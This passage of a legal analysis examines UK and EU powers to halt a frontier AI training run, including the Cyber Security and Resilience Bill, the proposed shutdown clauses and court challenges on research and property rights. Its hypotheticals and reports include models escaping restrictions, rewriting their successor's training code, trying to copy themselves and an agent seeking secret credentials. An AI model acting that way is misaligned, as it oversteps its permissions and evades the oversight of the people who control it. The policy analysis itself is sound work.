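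Ministers must normally consult the organisation before giving it a direction, and put a copy of the direction before Parliament. They can skip either step if taking it would be contrary to national security. They can also withhold the copy if publishing it would unreasonably damage somebody's commercial interests. They can forbid the recipient to reveal that the direction exists.

The Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked in committee whether a parliamentary mechanism could scrutinise directions that the public could not see in full, and the minister answered "Yes". Spencer raised the subject again two weeks later in a point of order, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). Without such scrutiny, a secret order to stop a training run could stay hidden from everyone except the company, officials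 and perhaps a judge, since the company can ask a court to review the decision.

The maximum penalty for disobeying a direction is 10% of turnover or £17 million, whichever is higher. If the breach continues, the minister can impose a penalty of up to £100,000 a day. The maximum penalty for revealing a secret direction is £10 million.

The maximum penalty could vary greatly depending on whose turnover counts. Suppose the London laboratory has a turnover of £500 million and its American group has £20 billion. The maximum would be £50 million if ministers counted only the laboratory's turnover and £2 billion if they counted the group's. The UK government intends to count only the turnover of the company that received the order by default, with rules on when to include the rest of its group.

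After the Bill becomes law, the power will not be available until ministers make regulations to bring it into force and to define turnover.

### Which data centres are covered?

The Bill covers UK data centres whose computers can draw at least 1 megawatt of electricity, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the data centre only for its own use. One megawatt can power roughly 800 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so any British site capable of training a frontier model would be far above both thresholds.

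During the Lords second reading, the government said that data centres above the thresholds would count as essential services and have to take steps to secure their networks, according to Westminster Brief. These duties would fall on the operator, so a colocation company would have to protect its site and report serious incidents, but would not have to find out what its tenants were training.

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on technology regulation, proposed letting the communications regulator Ofcom add smaller data centres if an incident at one could seriously affect the economy or society. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes her amendment among those proposed by 26 August. It would have made little difference to frontier training, which needs large sites.

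The location of the computers matters more than the exact threshold, because the London laboratory trains its models mostly in the United States, where the Bill does not regulate data centres.

### Is a frontier developer covered?

A company that trains powerful models would come under the Bill only if it also did something else that the Bill regulates.

| What the developer does | Would the Bill cover the developer? |
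|---|---|
| Trains models on rented computers | No, but it would cover a large UK data centre that houses them |
| Runs its own UK data centre of 10 megawatts or more | Yes, as the operator of an essential service |
| Runs a search engine or sells cloud computing | Yes, as a digital service provider, unless it is a small firm |
| Sells access to an AI model | Unclear |
| Uses AI agents to manage customers' computer systems | Possibly, as a managed service provider |
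| Supplies a model on which an essential service depends | Only if a regulator designates it a critical supplier |

Google is covered because it runs a search engine and sells cloud computing. But ministers may not be able to send an order to Google DeepMind, because a different company in the group may provide those services.

Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to add "an AI product or service" to the list of digital services. They said the amendment was meant to test whether the list already covered chatbots and AI agents. A developer could argue that it is not a cloud company because it sells answers from a model rather than the use of computers.

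A regulator can designate a supplier as critical if trouble with its computer systems could disrupt an essential service and significantly affect the economy or society. If several hospitals relied on the London laboratory's older model to prioritise emergency patients, the laboratory might qualify. It probably would not if doctors used the model only to draft letters, because they could write the letters themselves.

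In August the government proposed amendments that would also let ministers give directions to companies that the NIS rules do not otherwise regulate. Ministers would specify these companies in regulations, by name or by type. They could specify only companies that carry on an activity they consider essential to the economy or daily life, or that supply something without which such an activity would be at risk of disruption.

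Both Houses would normally have to approve the regulations first, but in urgent cases ministers could make them immediately and seek approval within 28 days, not counting longer parliamentary breaks. If Parliament refused, anything already done under the regulations would remain valid. Ministers could therefore bring a developer under the power in a day if hospitals, banks or other essential services depended on it. A laboratory that only did research and had no customers would be much harder to include.

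The same amendments would let the chancellor of the duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, issue directions. They were among 64 government amendments that expanded the Bill, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

### Could a direction stop internal research?

Even if a developer is covered, the direction must deal with a compromised computer system. The August amendments define compromise broadly to include anything that makes a system less secure or reliable, any unauthorised access, and any interference with the system or exploitation of it. They also require the system to be one that the recipient uses or relies on for essential work, or one associated with it.

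Suppose the London laboratory serves British hospitals from a data centre in Slough and runs an unreleased model on the same network. During an experiment, the model gets past its restrictions and starts changing the software that the hospitals use. The laboratory's system has been compromised, and the risk to hospitals could be a risk to national security. If the laboratory were covered by the Bill, ministers could order it to disconnect the model and stop the experiment, which would be a halt order. They could also direct it to carry out a technical investigation.

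They could send a similar order to the operator of the data centre, which would be covered in any case because of its size. The operator would need to cut off only the servers running the model. This may be the Bill's most useful addition, because the operator has less reason than the developer to resist. The order would be harder to justify if the unreleased model ran in a separate building and had never been connected to the hospital service.

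If the laboratory's model were instead attacking hospitals from computers in Oregon, the compromised systems would belong to the hospitals. Ministers could tell the hospitals to disconnect those systems, but could not use the compromise as grounds for giving orders to a laboratory that did not rely on them.

A different problem arises when a laboratory is about to let its model run all its research. If the model is doing what the laboratory's managers want, nobody has compromised the company's systems. Ministers would have to argue that a model nobody can check threatens the reliability of those systems. They could argue this because a threat is enough, but they would also have to connect the research systems to an essential service. AISI's November letter gave a general warning and would not establish that connection.

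### Orders to stop using a supplier

The government's August amendments would also let ministers give directions about suppliers. If a power company's use of the London laboratory's model could endanger national security, ministers could order the company to stop using the model, remove it or change how it worked. Ministers could also set up a scheme requiring companies to refer certain purchases to the government. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, called this a "parallel high-risk vendor regime", according to Mondaq.

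Such a direction would restrict a developer's sales. The London laboratory could lose some important customers, but it could continue its research. Ministers would have to publish a summary of each direction, leaving material out only where national security or commercial harm justified it, and report each year on how many directions they had given. The annual report would not count directions under clause 43, so Parliament could know more about bans on suppliers than about orders to stop an activity.

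### Losing control of an AI agent

On 19 October the government proposed a clause on incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, a system that can carry out a series of tasks without a person approving each one. The Lords agreed to the clause a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government understand how such incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Ministers would set the details in regulations after consulting industry.

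Smith argued that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If the regulations went that far, officials could ask the American parent about an unreleased model, although they would have difficulty inspecting its offices in California. Even then, the clause would allow only disclosure and inspection, so a developer that complied could keep training its models.

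It is not clear what counts as losing oversight or control. Miller's *Cyber security* reports that in the Commons debate in late November, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her. Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors its own AI agents, pointed out that a business cannot lose oversight it never had. A laboratory that had never checked its agents' work might use that as a defence, though a court would probably be reluctant to reward its carelessness.

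The clause also applies only when there is an incident. Miller described an agent at HelmGuard that tried to obtain secret credentials from the company's live systems. The company's defences stopped it, so there was no incident to investigate. He said companies would report such near misses voluntarily, if at all. Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer who ran the telecoms company TalkTalk when hackers stole its customers' data in 2015, had proposed making regulated organisations report near misses within 72 hours.

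Near misses would be especially useful evidence about internal research. If an unreleased model tried and failed to copy itself, officials would learn more from that attempt than from a general warning, and they would learn it before anyone was harmed. The regulations could partly fill the gap by defining an incident to include failed attempts, but it is doubtful that the clause would allow this.

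### The shutdown proposals

After Alex Sobel's proposal for "last-resort" powers failed in the Commons, Clement-Jones proposed a clause with the same title in the Lords, with support from Kidron and Harding. The clause, as listed by UK Parliament, would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving themselves the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems available to many people or to essential services.

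Like Sobel's version, the clause applied only once an AI system had contributed to a failure that posed a "catastrophic risk". The text defined this as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Ministers would have needed reasonable grounds to believe these conditions were met.

An unreleased model would not have counted as widely available, so ministers could not have ordered the London laboratory to switch off that model alone. But they could have shut down the data centre it ran in, because the definition of an emergency covered any AI system operating from a data centre. A hospital with records in the same building might have lost access to them. The clause would have controlled dangerous AI better if it had let ministers switch off a single unreleased model.

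The clause emphasised preparation more than other emergency laws do. Data centres and AI companies would have had to install equipment that made a shutdown possible, keep secure lines of communication with the government, and practise shutdowns. After a shutdown, they would have had to report what went wrong and fix it before restarting. Breaking these rules could have led to two years in prison. The text did not expressly make it an offence to ignore a shutdown order, so the regulations would have needed to address this.

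Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown and try to arrange a debate in each House. If officials closed a building or turned off a system themselves, they would have had to give written reasons. The company could then have gone to the High Court, which could have cancelled the measures or ordered compensation.

Two other proposals would have applied to AI before an emergency. Clement-Jones wanted AISI to be able to set safety standards for some frontier systems, inspect their developers and suspend a system's deployment if it failed them. His clause might have covered a company's use of its own unreleased model, because it did not limit "deployment" to customers. But the clause would have covered only systems that posed a material risk to the computers behind essential services.

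Kidron's clause listed "red lines" that AI products should not be able to cross, including evading shutdown, and copying or improving themselves in ways that endangered computer systems. AISI would have had to approve each product before a company made it available in the UK. Although the list mentioned self-improvement, a company could still have used an unapproved model for its own research.

Sobel has a separate AI Security Bill, but a backbench MP's Bill rarely gets enough debating time to become law unless the government supports it.

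### Why did ministers refuse?

In February, the minister told the Commons committee that the Bill was "technology-agnostic", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. He opposed amendments that would have required organisations to report AI risks specifically, arguing that this would give one source of risk undue priority. The government's own clause on AI agents has since weakened this argument, because it singles out one technology.

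Ministers' main reply to Clement-Jones was that Britain could not simply turn AI off. That is a good reason not to rely on a shutdown power alone, but a weaker reason not to have one, because the clause was about particular data centres and systems, some of which would be in Britain. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, agrees with Clement-Jones that the government lacks powers it would need.

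Industry's objections are more practical. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that a large business may use thousands of models and agents, often from different suppliers. Turning them all off to stop one could do more damage than the original fault. The author would prefer companies to know which passwords and networks each agent can use, so they can withdraw its access without affecting anything else.

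That would often be the better response, and a court would expect ministers to consider it before ordering a shutdown. But the argument mostly concerns businesses that use AI. A developer's training cluster may be running one job for one company, so stopping it would affect far fewer people.

TechRadar also argues that a shutdown power would not have prevented this year's incidents, which resulted from badly configured tests. The power could still be useful, because it is meant to limit damage after an incident begins. A greater difficulty is that an incident may go unnoticed. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages for several days without anyone noticing, according to Mondaq, so ministers would not have known to order a shutdown.

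### Could ministers cut off the electricity?

Ministers already have two powers over electricity that could shut down a data centre, but both are meant to protect energy supplies.

Section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989 lets a secretary of state order a licensed electricity company to take, or not take, a particular action. The order must help protect electricity installations or reduce the effects of a "civil emergency", which the Act defines as a natural disaster or other emergency that, in the minister's opinion, is disrupting or may be likely to disrupt electricity supplies.

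If a model in a British data centre was attacking the power grid, ministers could order the local network company to disconnect the building. They might not have to wait for a power cut, because "may be likely to" is an easier test to meet than "about to occur". They could not use section 96 if the model was only stealing medical records. Nor could they use it to stop automated research because a later model might attack the grid, unless evidence made such an attack a realistic prospect.

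The Energy Act 1976 lets ministers regulate or prohibit the supply and use of electricity. Outside an energy emergency, they can use this power only to conserve energy. If an Order in Council declares an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies, they get wider powers, including the power to direct particular businesses. The government made such an order in September 2000, when protesters blockaded oil refineries.

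In a severe electricity shortage, ministers could restrict AI training so that homes and hospitals had enough power. The London laboratory would have to stop any work the restriction covered, however safe its model was. But a court could quash the restriction if electricity was plentiful and ministers had imposed it because they were worried about the model.

Cutting off a data centre's electricity might also take time to work. Many data centres have diesel generators that can run for a day or more, although an AI company may not have paid for enough of them to power a whole training cluster. The Energy Act 1976 also covers fuel, so ministers could restrict the diesel in an energy emergency. Disconnecting a shared building would affect every tenant, whereas a direction under the new Bill could require the operator to switch off only the relevant servers.

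## Would a halt survive a court challenge based on rights to research, business and property?

A three-month halt on one developer's largest training run would probably survive a challenge based on the company's rights if officials had specific evidence about its model, gave their reasons promptly and let its other research continue. EU judges have upheld a ban on a farm antibiotic that scientists had not yet proved dangerous. But courts have also struck down orders against an Iranian bank and a Saudi businessman, even though the orders were meant to stop nuclear weapons and terrorism.

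The question of rights arises only if some law allows a halt in the first place.

### Which rights could a developer rely on?

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights always binds the EU institutions, so it would apply to a halt under Article 122. It binds member states only when they implement EU law, but the Court of Justice reads this condition broadly. In a 2020 ruling against Hungary, excerpted in the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *CJEU Case C-66/18 / Judgment* (2020), the court held that a state is implementing EU law when it restricts a treaty freedom, such as the freedom to provide services, and defends the restriction as in the public interest. The Charter would therefore probably apply to a French halt that affected the Paris company's services in other EU countries.

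The Charter no longer applies in the UK, so the London laboratory would rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that British courts apply through the Human Rights Act 1998. Judges can quash a minister's order or emergency regulations that breach the Convention. If an Act of Parliament breaches it, they can only declare that it does and leave Parliament to decide whether to change it.

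| | EU Charter | European Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Article 13: scientific research "shall be free of constraint" | No separate right; partly protected by freedom of expression in Article 10 |
| Business | Article 16: freedom to conduct a business | No equivalent |
| Property | Article 17 | Article 1 of Protocol 1 |

None of these rights is absolute. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and serve an aim of general interest or protect other people's rights. It must also be proportionate, which means suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. The Convention leads to much the same test.

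The freedom to conduct a business is the easiest right to invoke against a halt, but Eurac Research, an Italian institute, notes that the Court of Justice has hardly ever found a breach of it. The institute adds that the court allows public authorities to intervene in business in a broad range of ways.

### Does scientific freedom protect a company?

The Hungarian case is the main authority on Article 13. In 2017 Hungary required universities based outside the European Economic Area to have the backing of a treaty between Hungary and their home country. It also required foreign universities to teach in their home country. The Central European University in Budapest could not easily meet these requirements. The Court of Justice found that these conditions could deprive universities of the independent organisation they need for research and teaching, and that Hungary had breached Articles 13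 and 16. By then the university had moved most of its teaching to Vienna.

As of January 2026, this was the only judgment on Article 13, according to Kosta and Müller-Elmau (2026) in the essay collection *Mapping Article 13*. It concerned the Article's second sentence, which protects academic freedom. The Paris company would rely on the first sentence, which protects scientific research and does not specify who must be doing it. The company could also cite the principles for researchers quoted in the University of Namur's *Freedom of Research*. These accept that intellectual property may limit researchers' freedom "particularly in the industrial sector", which implies that industrial researchers have some freedom.

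The company's research may not serve the purposes for which the law protects science, which would weaken its case. Kosta and Müller-Elmau describe three common justifications for academic freedom: the search for truth, the needs of democracy and personal autonomy. A study of how models deceive people, written for publication, serves the first two well. A training run whose results the company will keep secret serves them much less, because outsiders cannot check the results or learn from them.

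A court would probably accept that some of the company's work is scientific research, but give that fact limited weight. The AI Act's research exclusions would not decide the question, because they limit the Act's scope and do not define the Charter right. Even if Article 13 fully protected the company, the right may be subject to the limits authorised by Article 10 of the Convention, according to the official explanation in FRA's *Article 13*. Those include limits for national security, public safety and health.

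A challenge based on the right to research would be even harder to make in Britain. Article 10 protects the right to "receive and impart information and ideas" (*Freedom of Expression in Europe*, 2013), and engineers who cannot run a computation can still publish and discuss their ideas. An order that stopped them from talking to colleagues abroad would directly interfere with that right, and an export control that did so would also have to satisfy section 8 of the Export Control Act.

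EU law on research may become clearer, because in May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised to write the freedom of scientific research into a European Research Area Act. Kosta and Müller-Elmau point out that such a law could also bring more national measures within the Charter's scope. A French order affecting research might then come under the Charter even if it had no effect on trade.

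### Is a halt a taking of property?

Under Article 17 of the Charter, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Novel Freedoms*, a government that takes people's property must pay them fair compensation in good time. Rules on how people use their property need only be necessary for the general interest, although an owner who bears a heavy loss without compensation has a better argument that the rules go too far. The Convention makes a similar distinction between taking property and regulating its use.

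A temporary halt would almost certainly count as regulation of use. The company would still own its chips and model weights, could use the chips for other work and could keep selling its older model. In *Kadi*, the Court of Justice treated a much harsher measure, a freeze on all of a man's funds, as a restriction on his property rather than a deprivation of it.

The cost could still be large. Suppose the Paris company paid €2 billion for its chips and they lose their value evenly over five years. Leaving them idle for three months would waste about €100 million of that value, or less if the company found other work for them. The company would have a weaker claim for the profits it hoped to make from the unfinished model, because the Convention protects existing possessions, not future income.

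If officials deleted the only copy of the weights or kept the chips for good, they would be taking property. A halt that ministers renewed until the chips were obsolete would come close to doing so.

### How much evidence of danger is enough?

British judges assess proportionality by asking four questions, which UK Human Rights Blog (2013) quotes from the Supreme Court's ruling on the Iranian bank:

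1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

EU judges ask similar questions. Keeping control of a dangerous AI model is plainly an important aim, so the company would do better to dispute whether its model is dangerous. *Pfizer* is the leading EU case on acting before the science is settled.

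In December 1998 the Council banned four antibiotics that farmers put in animal feed to speed up growth. Scientists feared that animals would develop resistant bacteria and pass the resistance on to people, which would stop related drugs from working in hospitals. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin. The Council banned it even though the EU's own scientific committee had advised that there was too little evidence to find that it posed a risk.

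The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban in September 2002. According to its press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the precautionary principle lets authorities act before the reality and seriousness of a danger are fully apparent. But they need more than conjecture, and they may not insist on zero risk. They must first carry out as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows. Politicians then decide how much risk is acceptable, and can reject their experts' conclusion if they have carefully and impartially examined the reasoning behind it.

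General warnings about AI would probably not meet this standard. In its November letter, AISI noted a lack of proof that much more capable systems would be safe, but *Pfizer* requires some evidence that they are dangerous. The Council or French ministers would have a far stronger case with test records showing that the Paris company's model had rewritten parts of its successor's training code without permission.

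Officials might also use evidence about other models. In a companion case, the court let the Council ban another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without consulting the committee, because scientists already knew enough about other antibiotics of the same class. Tests of the company's previous model could similarly support a halt. The comparison is imperfect, because two AI models built by similar methods can behave quite differently.

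It is also uncertain how far *Pfizer* applies outside health and the environment, the fields in which EU courts developed the precautionary principle. Ministers would find a halt easier to defend if they feared that the model could disable hospitals than if they feared it could steal trade secrets.

### What if rivals abroad carry on?

The company would argue that a halt is pointless because developers in California and China will soon build an equally dangerous model.

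The British precedent that most helps the state is the UK Supreme Court's July 2025 ruling on sanctions against Russia, *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). Ministers had frozen the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen, and detained another man's yacht in London. Nobody could show that either measure had any effect on the war in Ukraine. The majority held that ministers needed to show only that each measure made "some plausible contribution", and that judges should consider the combined effect of all the sanctions. When the public interest is very important, a less direct connection between the measure and its aim may be enough.

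Whether a halt passes this test depends on how ministers define their aim. If the aim is to prevent a particular model from escaping the company's computers, stopping its training reduces the danger even if companies in California continue training theirs. If the aim is to slow the automation of AI research worldwide, a three-month delay at one company would contribute very little unless other governments were acting too. Ministers should therefore choose the narrower aim.

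### Would a milder order be enough?

Suppose the danger is that the company's unreleased model is changing its successor faster than staff can check. The company could suggest several alternatives to a halt:

- bar the unreleased model from the training code, and let people continue the run;
- require an engineer to approve each change;
- disconnect the training computers from the internet;
- let outside evaluators test the new model every week, and stop only if it fails.

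Ministers would find it hard to argue against the first alternative, because it removes the cause of the problem and leaves the company free to train. They would need to explain why it came too late. For example, the model might already have made thousands of changes to the code, some of which could affect how the successor behaves, and engineers might need three months to review them. The time needed for the review would also explain the length of the halt, which the company would otherwise attack as arbitrary. If the review finished in five weeks, the halt should end then.

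A halt can survive a challenge even if a milder measure was conceivable. British judges ask whether a less intrusive measure could have been used without unacceptably compromising the aim. Disconnecting the computers from the internet might not meet that test if the company needed the connection to run the cluster and could not reliably block the model from using it.

### Why this company?

The London laboratory has several competitors whose AI agents also write much of their code. If ministers halted only the London laboratory's run, the laboratory would rely on *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* in court.

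Bank Mellat was a large Iranian commercial bank with a substantial business in London. In October 2009 the Treasury ordered the whole UK financial sector to stop dealing with it, to hinder Iran's nuclear weapons programme. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the bank estimated that it was losing about $25 million a year in revenue, and it could not draw on €183 million of deposits. It had provided services to two companies involved in Iran's weapons programmes, but the trial judge found that it had done so unknowingly and despite careful checks.

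In June 2013 the Supreme Court quashed the order by five votes to four. According to the court's press summary, *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the majority considered it arbitrary and irrational to single out this bank, because the risk came from international banking in general and comparable banks posed the same risk. The majority also objected that the Treasury's justification in court differed from the one ministers had given Parliament. The minority would have given the Treasury more leeway and thought there were good reasons not to include every Iranian bank.

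If every frontier developer is automating its research at about the same pace, a halt on one of them would resemble the order against Bank Mellat. Ministers could avoid this by applying the same rule to all developers above a threshold, though this would interfere with more companies' rights. Or they could show how the halted developer differed from its rivals, for example because its model had attempted to escape or had failed a safety test that theirs had passed. They would also need to give Parliament the same reason they later gave the judge.

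### Is the balance fair?

The developer's best argument is that it would bear the losses for a danger the whole industry has created. Three months is a long time when competitors release new models every few weeks. Customers might sign long contracts with a rival and researchers might leave, and they might not return when the halt ended. The government's own experts admit they are very unsure. The developer could also argue that the public should pay for the halt if the public benefits from it.

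The state's best argument is that letting a dangerous training run finish could do much more harm than stopping a safe one. If a safe run is stopped, engineers can save a checkpoint and resume three months later, and the state can pay compensation. If a dangerous model escapes, nobody may be able to recall it. Ministers could add that Anthropic chose to delay for six weeks, so a pause need not ruin a developer.

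The state has the better argument when it has good evidence about the particular model. Without such evidence, the same argument would justify stopping almost any research that someone could imagine ending in disaster, which is why *Pfizer* requires more than conjecture. Promising compensation would improve the state's chances, although the law probably does not require it.

### How far would British judges defer to ministers?

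In *Shvidler* the majority held that a court must decide for itself whether a measure breaches somebody's rights, and cannot just check that the minister followed the right steps. But it gave ministers a wide margin on national security and foreign policy, where they have more expertise than the courts and a special constitutional responsibility. *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects* (Zybutz, 2025) describes the appeals as a test case for the sanctions regime. Two months before *Shvidler*, the Supreme Court had unanimously rejected an appeal by a woman who had lost her British citizenship on national security grounds, a decision Turner discusses in *The Begum Legacy*.

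Ministers could expect similar respect if they relied on AISI's tests. The developer would reply that the argument from expertise favours the company, because its engineers understand the model better than any official. That might persuade a judge on a technical point, such as whether the model could reach the internet, but not on how much risk the country should accept.

In *Shvidler*, the court considered evidence produced after the original decision, right up to the hearing. Ministers defending a halt they had ordered on early signs of danger could therefore rely on later test results, but so could a company whose model had since passed its tests. The court also noted that Shvidler could apply for licences to meet his basic needs. A halt that let the company apply for permission to run safety experiments would likewise be easier to defend.

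Lord Leggatt dissented in Shvidler's case, writing that judges abdicate their responsibility if they let the government decide whether its own order is fair to an individual. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025) compares his dissent to Lord Atkin's in *Liversidge v Anderson*, a 1941 case about wartime detention in which Lord Atkin alone refused to defer to the home secretary. Later judges agreed with Lord Atkin, but for now British courts must follow the majority in *Shvidler*.

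### Does the company have a right to reasons and a hearing?

In October 2001 the EU froze the funds of Yassin Abdullah Kadi because a United Nations committee had associated him with al-Qaeda. The Court of Justice of the European Communities annulled the freeze in September 2008. According to its press release, *The Court annuls the Council regulation* (2008), the Council did not have to warn Kadi first, since he could have moved his money, but it should have told him the reasons as soon as possible afterwards. It also never informed him of the evidence against him, so he could not defend himself. The Court found a breach of his property rights too, because he had no proper opportunity to put his case to the authorities.

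Kadi's case returned to the Court in 2013, after the Commission had frozen his funds again and given him a short summary of reasons. The Court held that at least one reason must be specific enough and supported by evidence, and that none of those given to Kadi met this test. A halt justified only by the claim that a model may be dangerous would probably fail too, but one justified by a dated list of the model's unauthorised changes could pass.

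British law is stricter about hearing a company before acting against it. In *Bank Mellat*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Treasury should have let the bank comment before making the order. The government can skip this step if it is impractical or would defeat the order's purpose, but the judges thought advance notice would not have defeated the purpose here, because the bank could rearrange its affairs just as easily after the order. The Convention's property right also requires a reasonable opportunity to challenge a measure, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Iranian Bank anti-terrorism restrictions order upheld* (2010) explains.

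Ministers have a good reason to act before hearing the developer, because it might copy its weights abroad. They could halt the run for a few days, hear the developer during that time, and then decide whether to impose the full three-month halt.

### Secret evidence

Some of the evidence might come from intelligence agencies, or show exactly how a model breaks into computer networks. British courts can hear such evidence in a closed session, without the company or its lawyers. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the material and argues for the company, but normally cannot discuss the material with it.

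The Supreme Court held its first closed session in the *Bank Mellat* case, after deciding by a majority that it had the power to hold one (UK Supreme Court (2013)). The judges later said the secret material had made no difference to their reasoning. New Law Journal's *Iran bank wins sanctions case* reports their view that appeal courts should sit in secret only when someone has convincingly shown a genuine need. The Justice and Security Act 2013 has since extended closed hearings to the main civil courts.

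Secrecy might hinder a developer less than it hindered the bank, because much of the evidence would concern the developer's own model. The developer could repeat AISI's tests if it knew what AISI had measured.

### Could the company train while it waits for a judgment?

The order against Bank Mellat expired in October 2010, more than two and a half years before the bank won its case. A three-month halt could also end before a court ruled on it, so a temporary suspension of the order might matter more to the developer than the eventual result.

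In 1999 Pfizer asked for the EU's ban on its feed antibiotic to be suspended. The president of the Court of First Instance refused, as he did in the other antibiotics case, and the president of the Court of Justice upheld one of the refusals. When deciding whether to suspend a measure, EU judges weigh the applicant's losses against the public interest, and usually put health ahead of financial losses.

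A British judge deciding whether to suspend the order until trial would ask whether the company had a serious case, whether damages could later compensate it, and which side would suffer more if the decision proved wrong. The company could point out that damages are hard to win from the government. But the judge would also give weight to the public interest in enforcing a safety order, and would know that the company could resume from its checkpoint if it won. The judge is therefore unlikely to suspend the order unless the government's evidence looks very weak.

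The company might do better to ask for a quick trial. In 2019, less than four weeks after Boris Johnson advised the Queen to suspend Parliament, the Supreme Court ruled that the suspension was unlawful. At that speed, the London laboratory could get a judgment with two months of the halt still to run.

If the Paris company won in the EU courts, the halt might not end immediately. When the Court of Justice annulled the freeze on Kadi's funds, it kept the freeze in force for up to three more months so that the Council could correct its mistakes.

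### Can a government suspend these rights in an emergency?

Article 15 of the Convention lets a state derogate from (partly suspend) many rights, including those to property and free expression, during a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The state may do only what the situation strictly requires, and must inform the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention. The Charter has no such clause, so the Council could not use this route for an EU halt.

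The UK derogated after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004 the House of Lords accepted that there was an emergency but ruled against the detentions, partly because British suspects who posed a similar threat remained free. Even with a derogation, then, ministers would still have to explain why they had singled out one developer.

The UK did not derogate from the European Convention on Human Rights during the Covid-19 pandemic. A halt on one training run interferes with rights far less than the lockdowns did, and the rights at stake already allow proportionate limits. Ministers would need to consider derogation only if they wanted to go much further, for example by detaining engineers to stop them from taking their knowledge abroad.
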